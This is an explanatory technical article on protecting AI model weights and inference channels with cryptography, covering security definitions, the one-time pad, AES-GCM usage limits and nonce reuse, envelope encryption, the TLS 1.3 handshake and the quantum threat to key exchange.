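# Cryptographic protection of AI model weights and inference channels: what is proved and what breaks it

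## What is protected, from whom, and what a security proof claims

A large AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone who has the weights and knows how they fit together can run the model. Companies that sell access to such models use cryptography to stop outsiders from copying the weights and to keep customers' prompts and the answers they receive private. Their tools are encryption, protocols for agreeing on secret keys, and processors designed to hide data from the people who run them. Several of these tools come with a mathematical proof of security. Each proof relies on stated assumptions, and an attacker who can violate one of them may be able to break the protection even though the proof is correct.

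### Two assets in three states

According to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), weights deserve special care because they condense everything that went into training, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief skips the training and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of its operations. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Many engineers already know the architecture, and the thief might infer it from the weights. The owner also cannot take back a leaked copy. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

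The other asset is the traffic on the inference channel, the path that carries prompts to a running model and answers back. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes three parties: the model's owner, the owner of the data in the prompts, and the provider of the machines. Each may distrust the other two. For example, a hospital may not want the model's owner to read its records, and the model's owner may not want the cloud provider to copy the weights.

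Both assets can be stored on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. Encryption protects the first two states well, with only ciphertext on the disk and TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic, covering the network. Data in use is harder to protect because running a model means multiplying matrices of weights by numbers derived from the prompt, and the hardware normally needs the unencrypted numbers to do this. Methods for computing on data without decrypting it exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for AI inference at the required scale and speed, so the weights and the prompt must be unencrypted somewhere.

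The usual approach is to decrypt the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the machine's operator. Before sending the decryption key, the model's owner can check the machine through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software it is running.

For arithmetic it helps to fix one file. The reference weight file has one trillion parameters at one byte each, so it takes up 1 terabyte, which is 10¹² bytes or 8 × 10¹² bits. Real files come close to this. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its one-trillion-parameter model Kimi K2, Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, gave the size of the repository as 958.52 gigabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Instruct*, a guide to running the model, lists its weights as 8-bit numbers and its smallest standard installation as sixteen graphics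 processors, so the decrypted weights of a single running copy lie spread over sixteen chips. The ratio of bytes to parameters is not a constant, though. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and occupies 1.56 terabytes according to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, which works out at about four and a half bits per parameter. (Moonshot gave both models away, so nobody needs to guard them. They serve here only as a measure of size.)

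### Four adversaries

RAND's catalogue runs to 38 distinct ways of attacking weights, by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, and it grades attackers by their resources, from opportunistic criminals up to states. For judging a particular protection it is more useful to sort them by what they can reach:

1. An observer on the network reads everything that passes between the customer and the data centre and, in the stronger version, also alters it.
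2. The operator of the machine controls the operating system, the storage and every other program on it. An intruder with a stolen administrator's password counts as an operator too.
3. A person with physical access can open the case, attach probes to the wiring between chips, or measure how much power a chip draws.
4. A customer with permitted queries breaks into nothing. This adversary sends prompts, reads the answers, and tries to work out from them something about the weights.

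An attacker may fill several of these roles at once, and a defence against one may do nothing about another. TLS prevents a network observer from reading the traffic, but not the operator, whose machine decrypts it. No encryption hinders the customer, because the service has to deliver the model's answers in readable form.

### What a proof consists of

A claim of provable security has three parts. The first is a security definition, which states precisely what an adversary may do and what counts as its success. The second is the adversary model, the part of that definition that describes what the adversary may do, including how much computing power it has. It is important enough to list separately. The third is a reduction, a proof that any successful attack on the scheme would also solve a problem believed to be hard. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, combine the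 first two parts by calling a scheme secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". This limits the adversary's power but not its strategy, so the proof must cover every way of using that power.

The "specified break" is hard to define correctly. For encryption, the definition that works is that the adversary can compute no function of the message from the ciphertext. Katz and Lindell report the weaker definitions their students propose. Many first say that no adversary can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted meets that definition. Next they say that no adversary can find the message, but a scheme that reveals 90% of an employment contract, including the salary, meets that one. Even requiring that the adversary learn no single character is too weak, because a scheme might reveal whether the salary exceeds $100,000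 without revealing any of its digits.

The standard way to make this exact is a guessing game. The adversary writes two messages of equal length. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose one, encrypts it, and gives the adversary the ciphertext. The adversary then guesses which message was encrypted. If it guesses correctly with probability *p*, its advantage is 2*p* − 1, which is zero for blind guessing and one for certain success.

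A cipher that replaces each letter with a fixed other letter fails this contest. The adversary submits AAAA and ABCD. If four identical letters come back, the message was AAAA, and otherwise it was ABCD. The adversary's advantage is 1, even though it has not found the key. The leaky salary scheme also fails, because the adversary can submit one contract from each side of the $100,000 line. The contest requires both messages to have equal length because ordinary encryption does not hide length.

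### The one-time pad

With one cipher, every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero. The sender and receiver share a key *k* of random bits, the same length as the message *x*. The sender combines the two bit by bit with XOR, which gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ, and transmits *y* = *x* ⊕ *k*. XORing with the same key again undoes the first XOR, so the receiver recovers *x* by computing *y* ⊕ *k*. For example, if the message is 0110 and the key is 1011, the ciphertext is 1101.

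Suppose an eavesdropper sees the ciphertext *y* and wants to learn the message *x*. For each candidate *x*, exactly one key produces *y*, namely *x* ⊕ *y*. All *n*-bit keys are equally likely, so each candidate leads to *y* with the same probability, 2⁻ⁿ, and seeing *y* gives no reason to favour one candidate over another. Trying every key does not help, because it produces every possible message of that length. Security that holds whatever computing power the adversary has is called information-theoretic security.

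The proof uses the fact that the key serves once. Suppose the sender encrypts a second message, 0011, with the same key 1011, which gives 1000. The eavesdropper XORs the two ciphertexts, 1101 and 1000, and gets 0101, which is also the XOR of the two messages. In general

*y*₁ ⊕ *y*₂ = (*x*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*x*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂,

and the key has vanished. For model weights this would be a disaster. Imagine a company that adapts a published model to its own private purpose, and a backup program that encrypts the original and the adapted version with the same pad. A thief who takes both ciphertexts and XORs them sees a 0 wherever a bit stayed the same and a 1 wherever it changed. The original is public, so the thief XORs that in as well, and the private model drops out complete. None of this takes any codebreaking.

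### Comparison with an ideal system

The one-time pad also gives the simplest example of a different style of definition, which starts from the service users want. In *Cryptographic security of quantum key distribution*, Portmann and Renner (2014) describe an ideal channel that delivers a message and reveals only its length to an eavesdropper. A distinguisher gets access to either the real system or the ideal one. It chooses the message, sees what arrives, taps the line in between, and must guess which system it has.

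A distinguisher could easily tell these two systems apart, because the real line carries a ciphertext and the ideal channel gives the eavesdropper only the message length. The definition therefore allows a simulator, a program attached to the ideal channel that makes up a fake ciphertext from the length alone. If no distinguisher can tell the fake ciphertext from the real one, the eavesdropper learns nothing from the real ciphertext except the length. For the one-time pad, the simulator outputs random bits of the right length. The real ciphertext is also a uniformly random string, so the two systems match exactly and the distinguisher is right half the time.

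Most real systems only come close to their ideal. Their distance from it, usually written ε, is the best distinguisher's advantage, again 2*p* − 1, and Portmann and Renner read it loosely as the probability that something goes wrong. These distances add up when one protocol feeds another. A key-distribution scheme within 10⁻¹⁰ of ideal, feeding a cipher within 10⁻¹² of ideal, makes a system within 1.01 × 10⁻¹⁰ of ideal. This is very useful in practice, because engineers build systems out of parts. However, ε does not measure how severe a failure is. Portmann and Renner point out that a scheme that leaks one bit of a key with probability ε gets the same rating as one that leaks the entire key with probability ε. For a model file of eight trillion bits, the first kind of failure would lose nothing that matters, while the second would lose the model.

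### Short keys and computational security

To protect the reference weight file with a one-time pad, its owner would need a second terabyte of secret random bits, delivered to the receiver in advance and guarded as carefully as the weights. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved, in work published in 1949, that every theoretically unbreakable cipher has the same requirements as the one-time pad, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. The hard part of unconditional secrecy is therefore generating the key, according to *Quantum Advantage in Cryptography* (2022). Quantum key distribution attempts to do this by sending quantum states of light to produce shared keys.

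Everyday encryption does not offer perfect secrecy. It stretches a short key, typically 32 bytes or less, into as many random-looking bits as the message needs. An adversary with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys of 32 bytes, and in practice only the right one would turn the ciphertext into a working model. The file is protected because nobody can carry out such a search. This is computational security, which holds against adversaries with limited computing power and rests on an unproved assumption that some problem is hard. One such assumption is that factoring large numbers is infeasible. Portmann and Renner (2021), in *Security in quantum cryptography*, say this assumption is based on a belief that nobody will greatly improve the known algorithms and that nobody can build a sufficiently powerful quantum computer.

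The reduction for this cipher starts from the assumption that no feasible computation can tell the output of the stretching procedure, *G*, from truly random bits. Suppose a feasible adversary wins the guessing contest against the cipher with advantage *a*. We can use that adversary to test whether a string came from *G* or is truly random, by playing the contest with the string as the pad and answering "*G*" whenever the adversary guesses correctly. If the string is random, the cipher is the one-time pad and the adversary is right exactly half the time. If the string came from *G*, the adversary is right with probability (1 + *a*)/2. The test therefore answers "*G*" more often for *G*'s output than for random bits, by a margin of *a*/2, so a worthwhile attack on the cipher would refute the assumption.

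This reduction loses only a factor of two. Others lose far more, which matters when engineers choose key sizes. Suppose no feasible attack solves the hard problem with probability above 2⁻⁸⁰, and the reduction divides the adversary's advantage by the number of messages encrypted. After 2³⁰ (about a billion) messages, the theorem guarantees only that the advantage is at most 2⁻⁵⁰.

### Where a proof stops

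A security proof establishes nothing about what its model omits. In the classic case, described by Katz and Lindell, engineers put provably secure encryption schemes on smart cards, the kind of chip found in a bank card. Attackers worked out the key by measuring changes in a card's power use during encryption. The definition was reasonable and the proof was correct, but the adversary in the model could see ciphertexts and could not measure power use. A side channel is any route for leaking information that the security definition omits, such as timing, message length or power use. Katz and Lindell suggest either extending the definition to cover power measurements or changing the hardware so that the original definition fits it again.

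The one-time pad has the same limits. Its proof assumes that the key bits are random and are never reused. It also covers only secrecy. An attacker on the line who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, and the receiver cannot detect the change. Bellare and Rogaway therefore treat privacy and authenticity as separate goals in their course notes on cryptography.

For protected processors, a vendor's list of what the product does and does not cover often serves as the adversary model. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers an administrator who tries to read a protected machine's memory and an attacker who looks for unencrypted weights on a disk. It excludes side channels and physical attacks. RAND's recommendations for its two highest security levels, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise, call for TEEs that protect against physical attacks. A developer who follows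 NVIDIA's document therefore still needs that protection for the models most worth stealing.

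## Authenticated encryption of stored weights and messages

Symmetric encryption normally protects both model weights stored on a rented disk and prompts sent to a data centre. It uses the same short secret key to encrypt and decrypt. The same company may encrypt the weights and later decrypt them, but a prompt passes between a customer and a server that may never have dealt with each other, so they need a separate way to establish a shared key. The cipher should hide the content and also expose any change to it, and authenticated encryption does both.

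### Secrecy and integrity as contests

The guessing contest described earlier gives the adversary a single ciphertext. Real adversaries usually see many and can often influence what the sender encrypts. The contest for secrecy under chosen plaintexts (IND-CPA) therefore lets the adversary request encryptions of any messages it chooses, both before and after it receives the challenge ciphertext.

An adversary can easily win this contest if the cipher always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary asks for the encryption of one message, submits that message and another as its two candidates, and checks whether the challenge matches the ciphertext it already holds. To prevent this, the cipher needs an input that changes every time, called a nonce, which the sender uses only once with a given key. The nonce need not be secret, and the contest even lets the adversary pick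 the nonces, as long as it never repeats one.

The definition of secrecy under chosen ciphertexts (IND-CCA) also lets the adversary request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. A cipher that only XORs the message with a pad does not meet this definition, because the adversary can flip one bit of the challenge, request the decryption of the result, and flip the same bit back to recover the message. In practice, a server that tries to load any file it finds and visibly reacts to the contents can give an attacker partial information about decryptions.

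In the game that defines integrity of ciphertexts (INT-CTXT), the adversary collects ciphertexts for messages of its choice and wins if it can produce a new ciphertext that the receiver accepts, even one that decrypts to nonsense. This property protects a stored model against sabotage. Suppose a company keeps a copy of Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, encrypted only by XORing it with a keystream. An intruder who can write to the disk but doesn't have the key can XOR the published weights with a sabotaged version, then XOR the result into the ciphertext. The company's server will then decrypt the ciphertext to the sabotaged version.

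*Authenticated Encryption* (Bellare and Namprempre, 2000) relates these notions. Its most useful result is that a cipher with secrecy under chosen plaintexts and integrity of ciphertexts also has secrecy under chosen ciphertexts. If the receiver rejects every ciphertext that the sender did not make, the adversary learns nothing by asking for decryptions. Engineers can therefore bound the adversary's advantages against chosen-plaintext secrecy and ciphertext integrity separately and add them.

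### AES-GCM step by step

AES-GCM is one of the standard ways to meet both goals. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007) specified GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) for NIST, the US standards institute. AES is a block cipher. Given a key of 16, 24 or 32 bytes, it turns any 16-byte block into another, and no two inputs give the same output. GCM is a method for applying AES to longer messages.

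The sender supplies the key, the message, a nonce (normally 12 bytes) and, optionally, associated data. Associated data is information such as a sequence number that the receiver must be able to trust but that need not be secret. GCM authenticates it without encrypting it. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Encrypt a block of 128 zero bits with AES. The result, *H*, stays secret.
2. Append a 32-bit counter to the nonce, which fills a 16-byte block. Set aside the block with counter value 1.
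3. Encrypt the blocks with counter values 2, 3, 4 and so on, and XOR the outputs with the message. This is counter-mode encryption, a one-time pad whose pad comes from AES.
4. Line up the associated data, the ciphertext and a final block that records their lengths. Call these blocks *X*₁ to *X*ₘ and compute *S* = *X*₁•*H*ᵐ ⊕ *X*₂•*H*ᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ *X*ₘ•*H*. The dot stands for multiplication in a finite field, a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements in which division also works.
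5. Encrypt the block set aside in step 2 and XOR it with *S*. The result is the authentication tag, usually 16 bytes.

The receiver recomputes the tag from the ciphertext and compares it with the tag that arrived. If the two differ, the receiver outputs an error instead of the plaintext.

Step 4 works because the forger does not know *H*. Changing the ciphertext changes *S* by the value of some polynomial in *H*, and the forger must guess that value to correct the tag. A polynomial of degree *m* takes any particular value at no more than *m* points, so the guess succeeds with probability at most *m*/2¹²⁸. The chance therefore grows with the length of the message, which is why Dworkin warns against combining very long messages with short tags. Dworkin adds that each successful forgery leaks information about *H* and makes the next one easier. For the longest message GCM permits, about 2³²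 blocks, the chance is at most about 2⁻⁹⁶ per attempt with a full tag. At that length, a 32-bit tag would give no protection. NIST now intends to drop tags shorter than 96 bits, according to its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

### The square in the bound

The proof for AES-GCM assumes that AES with a random secret key behaves like a random permutation, a shuffling of all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks picked at random. Nobody has proved this about AES. Granting it, Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, give this bound on the adversary's advantage against secrecy:

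advantage ≤ (*s* + *q* + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Here *s* is the total number of 16-byte blocks of message and associated data under one key, and *q* is the number of messages. The bracketed sum counts AES calls: at most one per block, one per message for the tag, and one for *H*.

The square comes from a small difference between the AES pad and a truly random one, which would occasionally contain the same block twice. AES never repeats an output for different inputs, so its pad contains no repeats, and an adversary who knows enough of the message can notice their absence. *N* blocks form about *N*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches in a random pad with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the bound is the product, *N*²/2¹²⁹.

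For the reference weight file, *s* is 10¹² / 16, or 62.5 billion blocks, and the bound is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸. Encrypting a thousand such files under the same key would raise it a millionfold, to 6 × 10⁻¹², which is still very small. The bound does not include the chance of finding the key by brute force. Günther and colleagues estimate that an attacker who can perform 2⁸⁰ AES operations finds a 128-bit key with probability 2⁻⁴⁸. A 32-byte key makes this probability negligible, which is a good reason to use one for weights.

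### Cutting up a terabyte

The reference file is too long for a single GCM message. The counter in step 2 has only 32 bits, and the pad would repeat once the counter wrapped around. Dworkin therefore caps a message at 2³⁹ − 256 bits (2³⁶ − 32 bytes, or about 68.7 GB). RFC 5116, the corresponding internet standard, printed a figure one byte higher, which Smith (2017) reported as an error in *RFC Errata*. The 1 TB file needs at least 15 pieces (1 TB / 68.7 GB ≈ 14.6).

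A separate tag on each piece of a file proves that the piece is genuine, but not that the pieces belong together. An intruder who controls the disk could swap two pieces, delete the last one, or insert one from last month's version if it was encrypted under the same key, and every tag would still verify. To prevent this, the encryptor can include the file's identity and version, the piece's position and the total number of pieces in each piece's associated data, so that a piece in the wrong place fails its check. An intruder could still restore the whole of last month's file undetected. Detecting that requires freshness, the guarantee that data is current, which the loader can get only if it knows from another source which version to expect.

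Fifteen pieces is the minimum, but a poor choice in practice. The receiver should not use any plaintext before checking the tag, so a loader working with the largest permitted pieces would have to hold 68.7 GB of unverified data at a time. Splitting the terabyte into 1 MB pieces produces a million of them, and a 12-byte nonce and 16-byte tag for each add only 28 MB in total.

When the file crosses a network, TLS splits it into much smaller pieces, called records, of at most 2¹⁴ bytes (16 KB) each, so the reference file fills about 61 million. The current TLS standard derives each record's nonce from a count that both sides keep and never transmit. If an attacker drops, repeats or reorders a record, the receiver's count no longer matches the one used to encrypt the record it receives, so the tag check fails and the receiver must close the connection. A separate authenticated message marks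 the end of the data. If the connection closes without it, the receiver can't verify that everything arrived.

The same standard permits about 2²⁴·⁵ full-size records (some 24 million, or 389 GB) under one set of AES-GCM keys, so sending the reference file over one connection takes three sets. The older wording, which *5.5. Limits on Key Usage* reproduces, only advised that implementations "SHOULD" change keys before the limit. The replacement, which the RFC Editor announced in July in *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), requires an implementation to either change keys or close the connection.

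The figure follows from the bound. A full record holds 2¹⁰ blocks, so the limit is 2³⁴·⁵ blocks per key, and squaring that and dividing by 2¹²⁹ gives an advantage of at most 2⁻⁶⁰. According to Günther and colleagues, the designers of TLS chose this as their target for secrecy. In 2007, Dworkin called 2⁶⁴ blocks under one key, about 760 million times as much data, a reasonable limit for most applications. At that limit the bound equals one half, which guarantees almost nothing.

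Changing keys makes little practical difference for a single terabyte. When a protocol uses several keys, Günther and colleagues require a different formula, which covers an attacker who succeeds by breaking any one of them. For the reference file, it gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ under three keys and 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ under one. The limits matter for links that carry thousands of times more data.

### What happens when a nonce repeats

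Everything above depends on never repeating a nonce under the same key, and the safety margin is uncomfortably small. Dworkin considers this requirement almost as important as keeping the key secret.

If two messages share a key and a nonce, they share a pad, and secrecy fails just as it does with a reused one-time pad. GCM then fails in a further way, because the tags reveal *H*. Take two messages of one block each, with no associated data. In step 5 the sender XORs the same encrypted block into both tags, so it cancels when the attacker XORs them, and so does the length block:

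*T*₁ ⊕ *T*₂ = (*C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂)•*H*²

The attacker knows everything in this equation except *H*. Dividing gives *H*², which determines *H* because every element of this field has exactly one square root. Longer messages give a polynomial of higher degree, which may leave several candidates for *H* to test.

With *H*, the attacker can alter the ciphertext of any message sent under that key, including those with unique nonces, and calculate a matching tag for as long as the key is in use. An attacker who also knows the original message, as with published weights, can replace it with any content of the same length. The AES key stays secret, so an attacker who only eavesdrops still cannot read messages whose nonces were never reused.

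In a 2016 internet scan described in *Nonce-Disrespecting Adversaries*, Böck, Zauner and colleagues found 184 web servers that repeated nonces in TLS connections, some of them belonging to financial institutions. They also demonstrated an attack that injected content of their choosing into an encrypted session. More than 70,000 other servers picked nonces at random, which risks a repeat on a connection that carries enough data. TLS 1.2, the version in use at the time, let the programmer choose part of the nonce, whereas in TLS 1.3 the record count determines it.

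No protocol manages nonces for a company that encrypts its own files. A counter is the obvious source, but it can go backwards, for example when a power cut wipes it from memory or an administrator restores a virtual machine from a snapshot. Several backup machines that share a key may also all start from zero and so repeat nonces. Dworkin proposes reserving part of the nonce (he suggests 32 of its 96 bits) for a number that identifies the device, and storing the counter so that after a power cut it resumes ahead of the last value used. Gueron observes in a draft proposal for a variant of GCM that many systems avoid this bookkeeping by drawing nonces at random. Dworkin allows this for at most 2³² messages per key, which keeps the chance of any repeat below 2⁻³².

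Misuse-resistant modes limit the damage from a repeated nonce. In AES-GCM-SIV, the sender computes the tag from the nonce, the associated data and the whole message, then uses that tag as the starting point of the counter. Two different messages under the same nonce get different tags (except with negligible probability), and therefore different pads, so a repeated nonce reveals only whether two messages were identical. With nightly copies of a model in training, an observer would learn which pieces had not changed since the night before, but nothing about their contents. However, the sender must read the entire message before producing the first byte of ciphertext. Günther and colleagues recommend such a mode wherever an application can't guarantee unique nonces, though they describe its tolerance of repeats as limited.

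In January 2025, NIST asked for comments on adapting GCM to very high volumes of data, either by using a cipher with larger blocks or by deriving fresh nonce-key pairs. In its June 2026 call, it proposed a wider version, wGCM, with 192-bit nonces. A system could draw these nonces at random for 2⁶⁴ messages with only about a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of a repeat. There is no draft text yet.

### Envelope encryption

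The remaining question for stored weights is where to keep the key. Leaving it on the same disk would defeat the purpose. The usual arrangement involves a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that performs cryptographic operations with keys that it does not export. An HSM is too slow to process a terabyte, so the work has two layers:

1. The program that saves the model generates a random 32-byte data key and encrypts the pieces of the file with it.
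2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts ("wraps") it under a master key and returns the result. With AES-GCM, the wrapped key takes 60 bytes, including nonce and tag.
3. The program stores the wrapped key next to the file and erases the data key from memory.
4. To load the model later, an authorised machine sends the wrapped key to the HSM, gets the data key back, and decrypts the file.

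This is envelope encryption. To replace the master key, the owner rewraps 60 bytes instead of re-encrypting the terabyte file. Destroying every copy of the data key, wrapped or not, makes every copy of the file unreadable, including forgotten backups. Using a new data key for each file also prevents most nonce problems, because the pieces can be numbered from zero and those numbers used as nonces. A nonce is still reused if a program changes a piece and encrypts it again under the same key and number.

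By this bound, the ciphertext gives an adversary without the data key an advantage of about 10⁻¹⁷. The owner can therefore put the terabyte of ciphertext on ordinary storage and concentrate on guarding a 32-byte key.

A key is also easier to steal than the weights. Copying a terabyte over a one-gigabit-per-second line takes more than two hours, and somebody may notice, whereas a 32-byte key fits into a single network packet. A company that lets the ciphertext circulate freely because it is encrypted loses the protection that the file's size provided, since anyone who already has the file needs only the key. The HSM unwraps the key for whoever presents valid credentials, so a thief may need only a stolen administrator's password and not have to break into the HSM. Stricter designs also require attestation before the HSM releases the key.

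### Length, timing and the moment of decryption

Message length does not count as a leak in any of these contests, and GCM's ciphertext is exactly as long as the message. For stored weights the leak is mild. An encrypted 1 TB file suggests about a trillion parameters at one byte each. The lengths of successive records can reveal much more about prompts and answers. TLS 1.3 lets the sender pad records to disguise their size, but the standard does not specify when or how much to pad.

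Timing is another side channel that the contests leave out. One comment in NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-38D* (2021) cites an attack by Bernstein, who recovered a complete AES key from a server on the network by timing its responses. The flaw was in the implementation rather than in AES as a mathematical function, because the program looked up values in tables and the lookup time depended on the key. TLS guards against a related leak by requiring the same error message for every record that fails to decrypt, so an attacker can't learn from the reply what went wrong.

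Finally, these definitions assume that the receiver holds the key and does nothing except decrypt, and that an attacker cannot see inside it. On a real server, the 32-byte data key is in memory each time the machine loads the reference file, and the decrypted weights stay in the graphics processors for as long as the model runs, which can be months for a commercial service.

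## Key exchange in TLS 1.3 and the threat from quantum computers

In the opening messages of TLS 1.3, called the handshake, the customer's program (the client) and the AI company's server agree on a key while anyone may be listening, and the client checks that it has reached the right server. Both steps must happen before AES-GCM can protect the first prompt to the company's model.

### The handshake, message by message

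The key comes from a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Both sides know a prime *p* and a number *g*. The client picks a random secret *x* and sends the remainder of *gˣ* after division by *p*. The server does the same with its own secret *y*. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by *p* again, and both get the remainder of *gˣʸ*. With *p* = 23 and *g* = 5, a client with *x* = 6 sends 8 and a server with *y* = 7 sends 17. The client computes 17⁶, the server computes 8⁷, and both get the remainder 12.

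An eavesdropper sees 8 and 17, and would have to recover the exponent 6 from 8. This discrete logarithm problem is trivial for numbers this small but infeasible for ordinary computers at the sizes used in practice. Most servers now use a version with points on an elliptic curve, where [*x*]*G* means the sum of *x* copies of the point *G*. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the problem for P-256, a curve that TLS supports, as finding *m* given the points *P* and *Q* = [*m*]*P*.

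A call to a model's API then goes as follows:

1. The client sends a random number, the ciphers it supports and its share, [*x*]*G*.
2. The server replies with a random number, its choice of cipher and its own share, [*y*]*G*. Both sides compute [*xy*]*G*.
3. Both feed this shared secret and a hash of the messages so far into a key-derivation function, which produces separate keys for each direction. The rest of the handshake travels encrypted.
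4. The server sends its certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a certain public key belongs to, say, api.example.com.
5. The server signs a hash of all the messages so far with the matching private key.
6. Each side sends a "finished" message, an authentication code over all the messages so far, computed with a key from step 3.
7. Both sides derive fresh keys for the data, and the client sends its first prompt.

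The exchange in steps 1 and 2 protects against an attacker who only listens. An attacker who can alter traffic could still run one exchange with the client and another with the server, and pass messages between them. The signature in step 5 prevents this because it covers both shares, and the attacker cannot sign a different pair. The certificate alone does not authenticate the server, since anyone can copy it. The Finished messages confirm that both sides hold the same keys and saw the same messages.

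The Logjam attack on older versions of TLS shows why the server's signature should cover the whole handshake. The attacker altered the client's first message so that the server fell back to a 512-bit prime, a size left over from old US export rules and small enough to break. The signature didn't cover that choice. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 scan in which 8.4% of the top million domains accepted such primes. In TLS 1.3, the same tampering makes the signature check fail.

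In most API calls, TLS authenticates only the server. The server identifies the customer by an API key, a long password sent inside the encrypted request, so whoever breaks the encryption gets the API key along with the prompt.

### What the proofs establish

Dowling, Fischlin and colleagues (2021) proved in *A cryptographic analysis of the TLS 1.3 handshake protocol* that the handshake produces keys with the intended properties. The proof uses a contest in which the adversary controls the whole network, runs as many sessions as it likes, and may obtain some keys. The adversary then receives either the real key of a session it has not compromised or a random string, and must guess which. A handshake produces many keys, so the analysis labels each one by whether the peer is authenticated, whether the key has forward secrecy and whether an attacker can replay messages under it.

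Forward secrecy means that past sessions stay secret even if someone later steals a long-term key. TLS 1.3 provides it because the server uses its long-term key only to sign. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the server from then on, but cannot read prompts from earlier recorded sessions, provided both sides erased *x*, *y* and the keys derived from them.

TLS 1.3 optionally lets a returning client send its first request immediately, encrypted with a key left over from an earlier connection. This "early data" lacks forward secrecy, and an attacker can resend it. On a model's API, a replayed request could bill the customer twice or make an agent repeat an action.

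Researchers have also checked the protocol with software. A tool such as ProVerif treats the cryptography as perfect and searches for any sequence of messages that reveals a secret or fools one side. Other tools check reductions like those Dowling and colleagues wrote by hand. Researchers began this work before the standard was final, and one question they asked was whether Logjam and similar attacks could return when a server still accepted TLS 1.2.

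All these results assume that the discrete logarithm problem and its relatives are hard, that nobody can forge signatures, and that the hash function does not give two different transcripts the same hash. The secrets *x* and *y* must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess either one can compute the session key. Finally, the certificate authorities must be honest and competent. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued themselves a certificate for Google's domains, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran without exploiting any flaw in the protocol.

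Finally, both endpoints must be secure. A certificate identifies a server by name but does not describe the software running on it. Attestation can describe that software, but Sardar found, in a formal analysis reported to an internet-standards mailing list, that using attestation in place of the certificate breaks server authentication.

### Why Diffie-Hellman falls and AES survives

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, would let a large enough quantum computer find discrete logarithms efficiently. Let *Q* = [*d*]*G*, with *d* unknown, and consider the point [*a*]*G* − [*b*]*Q* for whole numbers *a* and *b*. Increasing *a* by *d* adds *Q*, and increasing *b* by 1 subtracts it again, so making both changes leaves the point the same. The algorithm finds this repetition, which reveals *d*.

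An ordinary computer needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find *d* on a 256-bit curve. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the quantum algorithm that prepares *a* and *b* in superposition, a state that combines many possible values, and computes the point for all of them together. A quantum Fourier transform then makes values related to the repetition likely to appear on measurement, and an ordinary computer works out *d* from the results. Factoring has a similar repetition, so the algorithm also breaks RSA, the other common system for certificates.

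Nobody knows of such a structure in AES. The best general quantum attack is Grover's search, which finds one key among *N* in about √*N* steps. This reduces the search for a 16-byte key from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, and for a 32-byte key from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹²⁸. The steps must run one after another, so ten thousand machines are only a hundred times faster than one. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes that its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its five post-quantum categories.

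A company that encrypts its weights on disk with AES therefore does not need a new cipher, unless it wraps the data key with RSA or an elliptic-curve method instead of AES. A thief with a quantum computer could unwrap a key protected that way.

### Recording now, decrypting later

A listener can store a TLS session today and break it once a capable quantum computer exists. The recording contains [*x*]*G* and [*y*]*G* in the clear, and recovering either *x* or *y* gives the attacker every key of the session. Forward secrecy doesn't help because it protects against the theft of a long-term key, which this attacker doesn't need. Changing keys during a long transfer doesn't help either, because TLS derives each new key from the one before.

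This threat matters more the longer the data stays sensitive. Developers replace their leading models quickly, so weights recorded in transit today may have little commercial value in ten years. But a model that could help build a weapon would remain dangerous for as long as anyone can run it. Exposing a conversation about an illness or a crime can harm the person involved at any point in their life. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* adds to these examples trade secrets and other business information that must stay confidential for ten or twenty years. Employees now paste such information into prompts.

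Recorded conversations also take up little storage. A billion exchanges of 10 KB each take up 10 TB, the size of ten reference weight files. Decrypting them all would be much harder, because each connection normally has its own Diffie-Hellman exchange. At 18 minutes per key, the fastest time in the estimates below, one quantum computer would break about 29,000 connections a year. The attacker would have to choose targets, and a single connection carrying a company's weights would be an obvious choice.

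Signatures are less urgent to replace than key exchange. Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* notes that a forger needs a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so a signature checked today is safe from one built in 2035.

### How large a quantum computer?

Physical qubits have error rates far too high for a calculation this long, so designs combine many of them into each logical qubit, which has a much lower error rate. The running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are three-bit operations that are resource-intensive on logical qubits.

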